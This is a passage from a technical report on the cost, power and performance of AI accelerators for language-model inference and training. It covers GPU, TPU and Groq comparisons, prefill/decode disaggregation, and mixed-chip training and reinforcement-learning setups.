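| 224 | 2.6 | 2.1 | $0.115 | $0.096 |

The GB300 produces more tokens per megawatt at all three speeds, but the MI355X is cheaper per token at the highest speed, 224 tokens a second. Each chip accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of provisioned power, so output per megawatt follows output per chip. An MI355X costs about $1.50 an hour and a GB300 about $2.36, so the MI355X is cheaper per token whenever it produces more than about 64% as many tokens as the GB300. At 224 tokens a second, it produces 78% as many. At that speed, an operator short of power could reasonably choose the GB300, and one short of money could choose the MI355X. The exact margins are less certain because, for systems that separate prefill from decode, InferenceX divides by the number of chips in only one group instead of the total.

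Google's TPUv7 shows a similar split between speed and cost. The first outside measurements appeared in September in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which tested the chip on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, in 8-bit format. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At most speeds, the TPU produced fewer tokens per chip than the GPUs, but its tokens cost less because the chip costs less per hour.

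At 20 tokens a second, the TPU also produced slightly more output per chip and 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. At Google's own cost, which the article estimates at $1.03 per chip-hour, that lead would be 77%. In this test, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on the TPU and 3.8 seconds on the B200.

Both results depend on the 8-bit format. The TPUv7 has no native 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's GPUs still lead in that format, though using it loses some quality. The GB300 also had an advantage of about 30% per dollar at moderate response times when it used separate chips for prefill and decode, which Google's public software could not yet do well.

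By the end of November, InferenceX also included Amazon's Trainium3. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 and the TPU now match or beat the GB300 on cost per token in some tests. The benchmark does not establish how Cerebras and Groq chips compare with current GPUs. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, SemiAnalysis' catalogue of GPUs, lists only Nvidia's and AMD's.

### Google's separate chips for training and inference

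Google's earlier pairs of TPUs were larger and smaller versions of much the same architecture. In the eighth generation, which it announced in April 2026, the training chip and the inference chip have different designs. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, explain the change by the spread of reasoning models and of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In their view, hardware for these models needs more than extra peak speed. Tom's Hardware gives the specifications, from which the last row follows:

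| | TPU 8t, for training | TPU 8i, for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Operations per byte at peak | 1,930 | 1,170 |

The 8i, the inference chip, has a fifth less peak speed than the 8t but a third more memory and bandwidth. At 4 bits per weight, each byte holds two weights, and applying them to one token takes four operations. By the roofline rule, the 8i can reach its peak speed once it processes about 290 tokens at a time, compared with about 480 for the 8t. Reading KV caches raises both numbers in practice, but the 8i still leaves less of its computing capacity unused during decode.

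It also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company sized the SRAM for the KV cache of reasoning models. One chip's SRAM could not hold even the 0.54 GB cache of the earlier Llama 3 8B example, so Google presumably expects to spread caches over many chips or run models with much smaller caches.

Linking many chips makes communication delay important, as it was for Groq. In the 8i's new network, a message between any two of roughly 1,000 chips crosses at most about seven links, compared with about 16 in the training chip's layout. Based on the 8i's design, Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Nvidia's Rubin racks, partly because it can calculate in 4 bits.

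### Why the ranking keeps changing

**Batch size and required speed.** A system that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total but gives each user fewer per second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which making each user's output ten times as fast cut the output per GPU about thirtyfold. In November, the industry body MLCommons published an even larger range for a single Nvidia product, the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five. At the higher load, users received 32 tokens a second instead of 161, and one in ten waited over nine seconds for their first token.

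Chips lose output at different rates as the required speed rises, so the cheaper chip at one speed can be the more expensive one at another. On the model Kimi K2.5, a million tokens at 74 tokens a second per user cost $0.08 on Nvidia's GB200 rack and $0.18 on AMD's MI355X. At 99 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.33 for the GB200 and $0.26 for the MI355X. Speed also affects how Nvidia's own products compare. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that at 60 tokens a second, each GPU in a 72-GPU rack produced nearly three times as much output as a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server, but at 130 the advantage had almost disappeared. At the higher speed, batches are small enough to fit within one server, so the rack's larger network no longer helps.

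The same effect explains why published gains for Rubin over Blackwell range from 2 to 30 times. Ibarra and colleagues compared early Rubin results from CoreWeave with the GB300. They found that Rubin produced about twice the output per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, four times around 200, and 5.4 times at 300, mainly because the GB300 can barely run that fast. CoreWeave's headline figure of ten times compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not checked the results. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives the highest figure, which is the manufacturer's best case and applies to long agentic sessions. For a chatbot at ordinary speeds, twice the output is the more useful estimate.

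At very high speeds, a GPU spends most of its time starting and synchronising thousands of small programs, so memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB a second, and GLM-5 needs about 21 GB per token in 4-bit form, so bandwidth alone would allow 3,047 tokens a second for one user. The fastest conventional result on InferenceX in August was 181 tokens a second, with 8,000-token prompts. TileRT, software that compiles the model into one continuously running program, reached 340 on eight B200s, but it served only one request at a time. Groq and Cerebras build much of this coordination into their hardware, which gives them an advantage at the fastest speeds in addition to that of SRAM.

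**Prompt length.** A chip that meets a speed target with short prompts may be unable to meet it with long ones. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* has results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 200 tokens a second per user. The B200, B300 and GB300 all reach that speed with 8,000-token prompts, where the B300 is cheapest, but none of them reaches it on long agentic sessions.

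Long prompts also favour chips with more memory, because the system can keep old KV caches instead of recalculating them. In tests reported in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a B300 server running this model had room for 43 million cached tokens and a B200 server for 22 million. The B300 has only about 50% more memory, but the weights take up roughly 850 GB on either server, so the B300 has more than twice as much left for the cache. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server already had 91% of the tokens it needed in HBM, while the B200 server had 73% with about half as many sessions. But at 50 tokens a second per user on such sessions, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* shows that the B200 is cheapest and the B300 costs 47% more.

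Software can also change how chips compare while the hardware stays the same. In early October, a million tokens of agentic work on GLM cost about $0.062 on the B200 and $0.026 on AMD's MI355X, at 100 tokens a second per user. These October prices are derived from the changes listed in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*. Less than two months later, the B200's cost had fallen by 53% to $0.029, almost level with the MI355X's $0.028. A buyer relying on the October figures would have assumed that the MI355X still cost less than half as much per token.

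Energy per token depends partly on which tokens are counted. The GB300's best result in the GLM table works out to 0.12 joules per token, and Rubin's result at 300 tokens a second works out to about 10, even though Rubin is the more efficient chip. The GB300 figure includes cached prompt tokens as well as new ones, while the Rubin figure counts only new tokens, from a different model at a much higher speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) avoids counting tokens by measuring how many coding agents a megawatt can support at a fixed standard of service. Nvidia's Blackwell systems led its first results, in June, but a stricter standard or a different kind of agent could also change that order.

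## Splitting one model's inference across different chips

Running prefill and decode on separate groups of identical GPUs is standard industry practice, according to Hadidi's *Should You Split Decode?* (2026). Giving each phase a different type of chip is much rarer. It can save money or power, because prefill is usually limited by arithmetic and decode by memory. However, the prefill chips must send the decode chips a large KV cache for every request.

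### How a request moves between chips

Disaggregated inference handles a request in four steps:

1. A scheduler assigns the request to chips in the prefill pool. If the system has kept the KV cache for the start of the prompt, for example from earlier turns of a conversation, the chips process only the new part.
2. The prefill chips read the prompt, which produces the KV cache and the first token of the answer.
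3. The cache crosses the network to the decode pool. Some systems send each layer's share as soon as it is ready, while prefill continues with the later layers.
4. A decode chip adds the request to the batch it is already serving and writes the rest of the answer.

The scheduler also has to balance the two pools. If prefill runs ahead, finished caches wait for a free decode chip, and if it falls behind, decode chips sit idle. The right ratio of prefill to decode chips depends on the lengths of prompts and answers, which keep changing.

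Separate pools help even when all the chips are the same, because a long prompt no longer delays other users' answers. The main alternative keeps both phases on one chip and cuts long prompts into pieces, which the chip processes alongside decode steps. This avoids a transfer between chips, but response times vary more.

### The break-even rule

For a single request, the transfer adds a delay and the faster decode chip removes one. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, give the condition for a net gain over using the prefill chip for both phases:

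output tokens × time saved per output token > prompt tokens × transfer time per prompt token

The right-hand side is the size of the cache divided by the network speed. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, its cache takes 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes per token, or about 0.5 MB. A 2,000-token prompt produces about 1.05 GB, which takes 0.34 seconds to send at 25 gigabits a second (Gb/s) and 0.08 seconds at 100 Gb/s. Usami and colleagues assume that real links reach 80% of their rated speed, which raises these times to 0.42 and 0.10 seconds.

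In tests with one user, an Nvidia A100 took 11.9–13.6 milliseconds to decode each token, while a GroqRack, a system of 72 Groq cards, took about 3, saving roughly 9 to 11 milliseconds per token. After a 2,000-token prompt, moving decode to the GroqRack saves time overall once the answer is longer than 38–48 tokens over a 25 Gb/s link, or 10–12 tokens at 100 Gb/s.

A model with a smaller cache breaks even sooner. Llama 3 8B's cache is a quarter of the size per token, so it takes a quarter of the time to send. Sending the cache layer by layer during prefill reduces the remaining delay.

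### Fast decode for one user

Usami and colleagues measured each machine separately and calculated how the pair would perform. Their measurements give the following times for a request with 1,600 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens:

| | Prefill | Transfer at 25 Gb/s | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 alone | 0.1 s | none | 21.8 s | 21.9 s |
| GroqRack alone | 4.1 s | none | 4.9 s | 9.0 s |
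| A100 for prefill, GroqRack for decode | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |

The GroqRack's prefill is slow partly because the program Groq supplied reads prompts one token at a time. The larger problem is that the comparison is between 72 Groq cards and one A100 GPU. The model and one user's cache nearly fill the rack's memory, so it can serve only one request at a time, at about 330 tokens a second. With more than four users, the A100 produces more tokens in total, and with 32 short requests it reached 2,144 tokens a second.

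The pairing therefore gives one user much faster answers but requires a lot of hardware. The study doesn't include prices or power. The pairing would also need new software, since there is no standard way to move a KV cache between a GPU and another kind of accelerator.

### Cheaper chips for prefill

Another approach keeps the GPU for decode and uses a different chip for prefill. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an A100 using only about 3% of its memory bandwidth while it processed a 4,000-token prompt. A prefill chip could therefore use GDDR, the memory found in graphics cards, which costs about a third as much per gigabyte as HBM.

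They built such a system, HMA-Serve, and tested it on real hardware. Four GDDR-based cards from the chip company Tenstorrent handled prefill, an A100 handled decode, and a 100 Gb/s network connected them. The baseline was two A100s, one for each phase. The test counted how many requests a second each system could serve while at least 90% of them met limits on both the wait for the first token and the time per later token. The results, with the baseline as 1, were:

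| Model | Prompt / output tokens | Requests served | Requests served per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 512 / 512 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 / 384 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 / 256 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 / 64 | 1.85 | 3.0 |

The mixed system did worse than the baseline on the smallest model because an A100 can process a 512-token prompt in tens of milliseconds, faster than the Tenstorrent cards. With larger models and longer prompts, the baseline's single prefill GPU became overloaded. The per-dollar figures are based on a Tenstorrent card costing about $1,300, one-twelfth as much as an A100. At those prices, the last per-dollar figure should be about 2.8.

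Wei and colleagues also ran the same mixed hardware without splitting requests, so that each request stayed on either the A100 or the Tenstorrent cards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, splitting served only 1.1 times as many requests as this arrangement, so most of the gain came from adding cheap cards.

Chips from two manufacturers also store the cache differently. The Tenstorrent cards write it in an 8-bit format, while the A100 uses 16 bits and orders the numbers differently. HMA-Serve sends the 8-bit data unchanged, which halves the traffic, and the A100 converts it while reading. A transfer took 1.5–49 milliseconds, compared with about 0.9 seconds for prefill. Scores on three mathematics tests stayed within about 1.5 points of a full 16-bit system's.

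The advantage over GPUs newer than the A100 could be smaller. The study also compares prices but not power use, and power matters more to an operator whose site has no spare electricity.

*SPAD* covers both, though only in simulation. It starts from an H100 and removes what each phase uses least:

| | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 1.92 quadrillion | 0.54 quadrillion | 0.99 quadrillion |
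| Memory | 64 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM | 80 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Thermal design power | 596 W | 507 W | 700 W |
| Cost of silicon and memory | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Prefill speed | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode speed | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

The decode chip has about half the peak speed of an H100 but does nearly as much decode work, so a count in H100-equivalents would undervalue it.

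The simulated clusters served 70 requests a second with BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters, on two records of real traffic from Microsoft. Coding requests had a median of 1,500 prompt tokens and 13 output tokens. They needed 18 eight-chip prefill machines and 7 decode machines, and this specialised hardware cost 41% less than the alternative of 25 H100 machines. Conversations had longer answers, with a median of 129 tokens, and needed 8 prefill and 17 decode machines, which cost 19% less than 23 H100 machines.

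Power savings were smaller. For conversations, the specialised cluster's total thermal design power was 17% below that of the H100s, but only 2% below that of a cluster in which most of the H100s ran under a hypothetical 450-watt cap. An operator short of power could get most of the saving by capping ordinary GPUs, although it would need 27 machines instead of 23.

The same simulation gives operators little reason to use their older GPUs for decode. Adding A100s saved nothing on coding and raised both cost and power by about a quarter on conversations, assuming an A100 costs half as much as an H100 and uses half the power. The A100's memory was too slow to meet the response limits without many extra machines.

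### Prefill and decode in separate data centres

A company may already own different chips at different sites. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prefill on H100s in one data centre and its decode in another on H200s, which have more and faster memory. The link between the sites carried 20 Gb/s.

Such a link is far too slow to send every cache in full. Wang and colleagues calculate that 80 requests a second, each with 64,000 tokens of context, would need over 180 Gb/s, even with DeepSeek's heavily compressed cache. In their workload, AI agents repeatedly sent mostly the same prompt. On average, the decode site already stored the cache for 90% of each prompt, so the link had to carry only the cache for the remaining 10%.

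Transfers could take up to 20 seconds for requests with little stored cache. PDD handles these requests with a small relay group of H100s at the prefill site, which starts generating the answer while the cache is on its way. The relay then sends its text to the distant chips, which recompute the cache for those few tokens. The relay generated 6.2% of all output. With the relay, 90% of requests received their first token within 9.8 seconds, compared with 18.3 seconds without it.

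The full system used 600 GPUs and served 11.5 requests a second. The baseline used 704 H100s in one data centre, with separate prefill and decode pools, and served 9.0. The full system served about 50% more requests per GPU and 32–38% more per dollar. These figures are measurements, but the baseline slightly missed both response limits in the test. Because the baseline also separated prefill from decode, the gain comes mainly from using H200s for decode. The study did not test an all-H200 cluster, which might have done as well.

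Wang and colleagues also tested chips from five unnamed vendors, each on its own. One ran prefill at 81% of an H100 system's speed and decode at 210%, while another ran decode at only 3.5%. The first would pair well with H100s, but the two-site test didn't include any of these chips.

### Splitting attention from the feed-forward layers

During decode, each layer of a language model does two kinds of work. The attention part reads information about earlier tokens from the KV cache, and the feed-forward part applies weights to the result. A larger batch makes better use of the chip only in the feed-forward part, because all users share the same weights there but each has a separate KV cache.

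The difference is greatest in mixture-of-experts models. In each mixture-of-experts layer, DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to 8 of 256 groups of weights, called experts. Each expert processes only a small part of the batch, so the feed-forward chips need a very large batch to stay busy. But the caches for a batch that large may not fit in memory beside the weights. Using separate chips for attention and feed-forward work removes that conflict.

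The drawback of this split is constant communication between the chips. They exchange data twice in every mixture-of-experts layer, or 116 times per token in DeepSeek-V3, whereas a KV cache moves from prefill to decode only once per request. To hide the delay, the system divides its users into smaller groups, so that the attention chips can process one group while the feed-forward chips process another. It needs at least three groups if the two parts take equally long. Hadidi cites a report from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that it uses this split in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs.

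In *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), Forys, Wu and colleagues simulated a four-way split that separates attention from feed-forward work in both prefill and decode. Their program could design a different hypothetical chip for each part within a fixed power budget. With 100 prompt tokens for every output token, the four-way split produced 5–92% more output than an unsplit system on all eight models they tested. In the program's designs for decode, both kinds of chip had the fastest memory available, but the feed-forward chips had at least ten times the arithmetic speed of the attention chips.

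The advantage mostly disappeared when the program could choose only from GPUs that Amazon rents out. The program picked the H100 for 31 of 32 roles, which left little specialisation to exploit. For six of the eight models, separating only prefill from decode did at least as well as the four-way split. Forys and colleagues checked the parts of their simulator against a server with eight B200s, but did not check the simulator's predictions for a complete system.

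Hadidi's model, SiliconForge, gives less support for splitting decode. Hadidi used it to test whether a system that already has separate prefill and decode pools produces more output per kilowatt when decode is split further into attention and feed-forward work. The comparison covers four projected types of AI model and four classes of accelerator, including ones based on Nvidia's Rubin and Groq chips, in a 128-kilowatt system. With one class of chip throughout, the extra split changed output per kilowatt by between −10.4% and +8.1%. Hadidi treats differences below 9% as within SiliconForge's error, and no result held across the whole range of chip specifications. Allowing different chips for each part made little difference.

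The largest gain came from prefill, because the split happened to leave enough power for eleven prefill groups instead of ten. When prompts had no stored cache, prefill took 38–85% of these systems' power, so sizing the prefill pool well mattered more than dividing decode.

Hadidi suggests that better results elsewhere depend on which configurations are compared. In tests, FastAFD, a system that splits decode in this way, produced 35–45% more output per GPU than ordinary decode. SiliconForge roughly reproduces that gain for the published configurations, but predicts a 6% loss when both designs make the best use of the same number of GPUs. Hadidi has worked for the chip companies d-Matrix and Volantis Semiconductor, and one of the four accelerator classes is based on a d-Matrix product. SiliconForge also substantially overestimates the absolute output of single systems, so its comparisons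 deserve more weight than its totals.

### When splitting does not pay

When an answer is very short, faster decoding doesn't save enough time to make up for the transfer. In the A100 and GroqRack example, splitting loses time at 25 Gb/s if the prompt is more than about 50 times as long as the answer. A system that reads a long document and returns a single label far exceeds that ratio. The median coding request in Microsoft's records has 115 prompt tokens per output token, so by the same figures, splitting it would lose time at 25 Gb/s but save time at 100 Gb/s.

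AI agents often write short answers too. In Wang and colleagues' data, 30% of requests produced fewer than 100 tokens and another 42% produced 100–500. Without a relay, sending the cache between data centres took 43–56% of the total time for these requests.

Long answers can also make splitting wasteful, because power reserved for prefill chips goes mostly unused when there is little prefill work. In Forys and colleagues' simulation with custom chips, the four-way split produced 48% as much output as an unsplit system when prompts and answers were equally long. It produced 210% at ten prompt tokens per output token and 127% at a thousand. The break-even rule favours long answers, but it describes how quickly one request finishes when a fast decode chip is free, while the simulation measures the output of a whole system on a fixed power budget.

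The threshold of roughly ten to one does not apply to ordinary GPUs. On those, separating prefill from decode helped all eight models when answers were a hundred times as long as prompts, four when prompts and answers were equally long, and seven when prompts were a hundred times as long as answers.

For the split within decode, a link speed of 11–16 GB a second (about 90–130 Gb/s) for each attention chip was enough to reach 99% of the best output in three of Hadidi's four model types. Even the fastest links did not make the split clearly worthwhile at a normal response speed.

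A change in workload can leave specialised chips poorly suited to their work. When the simulated SPAD cluster for coding switched to conversations, eight of its prefill machines had to take over decode, and it served 55 requests a second instead of 70. It was still 23% cheaper than an H100 cluster with the same output, but its thermal design power was 7% higher, so H100s would have been better for an operator limited by power.

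Hadidi tested the same risk more broadly by changing the model type, context length, chip specifications or measure of success after the hardware was in place. The median system then fell 36% short of the best possible output. Changing the pool sizes and how the model was spread across the existing chips reduced the shortfall to 9%. This only works if the chips can do more than one job reasonably well, which is a reason to avoid very narrow designs.

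Some new attention methods compress the cache. This makes it easier to split prefill from decode, because there is less data to send between them, but it reduces the benefit of separate attention chips, because attention puts less demand on memory. Forys and colleagues varied the size of the compressed cache entry in each layer from 4,096 numbers to 128. For GLM-4.6, the four-way split's output fell from 2.0 to 0.81 times that of an unsplit system. GPT-OSS also dropped below the unsplit system, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed 17% above it. A data centre usually outlasts several generations of models, so the value of attention chips depends partly on how later models store their caches.

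### What companies have built

In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip much like SPAD's prefill design, which it planned to release at the end of 2026. The chip was to have 128 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM and, according to the reference page *Rubin CPX*, 20% faster 4-bit arithmetic than the standard Rubin GPU. In *Another Giant Leap*, Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) called it a game changer and argued that split inference needs specialised hardware to reach its full potential.

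Six months after Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, the chip was missing from its roadmap. Groq-based processors had appeared instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Nvidia told reporters that it was concentrating on those processors to speed up decode, according to ServeTheHome, but it never formally cancelled CPX. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* describes the chip as delayed, perhaps until the Feynman generation in 2028. According to an unconfirmed report, a redesigned version planned for early 2027 would use HBM instead of the cheap memory that justified the original design.

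Nvidia licensed Groq's technology on a non-exclusive basis in December 2025, and Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, joined Nvidia. The deal was worth $20 billion, according to 财联社's Chinese-language report *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). The first product is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with about 500 MB of SRAM each, or 128 GB in total. When the rack launched in March, CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reported that it would be available in the second half of the year.

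Rubin GPUs run prefill and the attention part of decode, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward part, according to Hadidi and Forys and colleagues, who draw on Nvidia's technical documents. This division lets the KV cache stay in the GPUs' large memory, but the two kinds of chip have to exchange data throughout every answer. News reports usually describe the division less precisely, with Rubin GPUs handling prefill and the Groq chips handling decode.

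NVIDIA announced on August 24, 2026 that the LPX was in full production. The cloud company Nebius was the first customer, and its racks were due to start work later that year, but there is still no public confirmation that they have. Operators have therefore been shown to split inference at scale only on GPUs. The best-known commercial pairing of two chip types is in production, but no public service has been confirmed to run on it.

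Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin and LPX together deliver 35 times the inference output per megawatt. Like the published gains for Rubin alone, this figure depends heavily on the response speed and the system chosen for comparison.

A benchmark by Artificial Analysis is better evidence of speed. The LPX generated 3,400 tokens a second with a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as competing platforms, according to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026). But the result does not include output per megawatt, and the model was Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to fit in one rack's SRAM. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take more than five racks. Hadidi estimates 3 kilowatts for every eight Groq chips, so keeping that model entirely in SRAM would take about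 500 kilowatts. To justify that much power, an operator would have to serve many users or charge a few of them a great deal.

Nvidia presents the LPX as an addition for customers who will pay more for fast answers. Jensen Huang has said he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space meant for coding and fill the rest with Vera Rubin systems. AMD plans to combine its own racks with Cerebras chips in a similar way, 财联社 reports. OpenAI already sells an "Ultrafast" mode on Cerebras hardware, advertised at 750 tokens a second, but a service like this can run entirely on specialised chips, so it may not split each request between two kinds of chip.

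## Training across mixed hardware and the software cost of variety

Inference requests do not depend on one another, so an operator can send them to whatever chips are free. A training run is a single job shared by all its chips. At each step, every chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine these corrections, called gradients, and update the weights before any can start the next step.

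### How slow chips hold back fast ones

Suppose a cluster has 50 chips that each do one unit of work a second and 50 that do half a unit, so its total capacity is 75 units a second. If every chip gets one unit per step, the fast chips finish after one second and then wait another second for the slow ones. The cluster completes 100 units every two seconds, or 67% of its capacity. The 50 fast chips could do that much alone. The general rule is:

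share of capacity used with equal shares = speed of the slowest chip ÷ average speed

If only 10 of the 100 chips are slow, splitting the work equally uses 53% of the total capacity. Switching off the slow chips would raise that to 95%.

Giving each fast chip twice as much work removes the waiting, and in principle the cluster then reaches all 75 units. Engineers can do this by assigning the chips different amounts of text or different numbers of the model's layers. If they divide the text, groups of chips with separate copies of the model have to add up their gradients at every step. This takes fast, closely coordinated communication, and each manufacturer has its own software for it.

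Dividing a model's layers among chips, known as pipeline parallelism, is simpler. The chips form a series of stages, and each stage passes its results only to its neighbours, often while calculating something else. Experiments that combine chips from different manufacturers therefore usually use one kind of chip within each stage.

A fast chip that takes more layers may run out of memory, though, because it also has to store more weights and gradients. The early stages need extra memory because they start on several pieces of text before the last stage has finished the first. A chip that runs short can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, or move data to the server's ordinary memory, but both take time.

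A pipeline also has idle stages at the beginning and end of every step. If all stages take equally long, the share of time they spend working is:

pieces of text per step ÷ (pieces of text per step + stages − 1)

With a batch split into 128 pieces, a pipeline of 16 stages is busy 90% of the time and one of 48 stages only 73%. Larger batches reduce the idle time, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token.

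### Experiments with mixed training

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on clusters of 768 to 2,432 chips, using up to four designs that they do not name. Chips with the most memory handled the early stages, and a search program set the number of layers for each design. The table compares the mixed cluster's speed with the combined speed of its chips when each design trained the same model separately.

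| Cluster | Tokens per step | Speed relative to separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips, three designs | 2 million | 90% |
| 768 chips, three designs | 6 million | 109% |
| 1,024 chips, four designs | 2 million | 77% |
| 1,024 chips, four designs | 8 million | 104% |

Mixing can exceed 100% because some chips were inefficient on their own. One design with 64 GB of memory had to recalculate intermediate results when it trained alone, but could avoid this when chips with 96 GB handled the early stages. The design with the highest peak speed had only 32 GB, and it trained more slowly alone than two designs with much lower peaks.

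Mixing worked less well with 2 million tokens per step, the same as in the separate runs. The published figures imply that adding 256 of the 32 GB chips to the other 768 raised the cluster's output by only 38% of what those 256 chips produced alone. Longer pipelines with more idle time probably explain much of this loss.

Tang and colleagues also measured training without their adjustments, on 1,408 chips of two designs. Giving every stage the same number of layers made each step 26% longer, even though the two designs were within 5% of each other when they trained separately. Sending data through the servers' main processors instead of directly between chips added 10%.

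*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that connected eight Nvidia H200s to eight AMD MI325Xs. The AMD chips handled 15 of LLaMA-8B's 32 layers and 12 of Qwen2-7B's 28. The mixed system reached 98.2% of the all-Nvidia speed on LLaMA and 94.4% on Qwen. These are presumably speeds per GPU, since the mixed system had twice as many GPUs as the Nvidia one. AMD's chips alone were almost as fast as Nvidia's, so the mixed system was only about 0.5% slower than the average of the two on LLaMA and 2% slower on Qwen.

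Losses may not stay this small with chips of very different speeds or in much larger clusters. The software was also hard to get working. Hu and colleagues report that training often froze during development, and that a poor division of layers can make a mixed system slower than its slower half would be alone.

Chips from different manufacturers can also give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because they add long lists of numbers in different orders and round as they go. To check the effect on training, Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four designs and compared its loss, a measure of prediction error, with the loss on an Nvidia A100. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within the team's limit of 1.5%. But 300 steps is too short to show whether small errors build up over a full run.

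*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 language models, compares training on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs with training on other GPUs and reports an average difference in loss within one-thousandth. This supports moving a training run from one platform to another, but the different chips did not have to combine their results within a training step.

An operator with a mixed fleet can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping each training run on one kind of chip. ZAYA1's developers trained it on 12 trillion tokens using only AMD's MI300X GPUs and AMD networking. They still had to write their own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a chip, according to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). Mixing chips within a run is worthwhile mainly when the operator can't get enough of any single type.

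### Why reinforcement learning is easier to split

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, coding and use of tools. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, mostly decode, and depends on memory speed, while updating the weights depends on arithmetic speed.

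The chips that generate attempts send finished text to the chips that update the weights, and receive new weights from time to time. The two groups do not have to exchange data at every layer or combine gradients. Many systems also let generation continue with slightly outdated weights, so neither group has to wait for the other. Developers limit how outdated the weights can get, because attempts generated with older weights are less useful for improving the current model.

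*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this division with two chips Nvidia made for China. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, and rents for $1.85 an hour. The H800 is much faster at arithmetic and rents for $5.28. Per dollar, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens as the H800, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as many tokens in training as the H20.

Each system in the comparison had a budget of roughly $163–171 an hour, enough for 32 H800s, 88 H20s, or 24 of each. In the mixed system, the H20s generated attempts and the H800s updated the weights. It trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as the uniform systems did, and could match their speed for up to 32% less money.

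The gain is larger than in most of the mixed training experiments because each chip does the work it is best at. The gain also depends on the generating chips having fast memory, which the A100s in the SPAD simulation lacked. Yan and colleagues compare rental prices, not power, so an operator with a fixed power supply would need a separate calculation.

Generation can itself run on several kinds of chip. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, used chips from three manufacturers and kept the weight updates on H800s:

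| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Cost per hour | Bandwidth per dollar of hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iluvatar BI-V150 | 0.80 TB/s | $0.22 | 3.6 TB/s |
| Huawei A910X | 1.94 TB/s | $0.67 | 2.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H800 | 3.35 TB/s | $2.00 | 1.7 TB/s |

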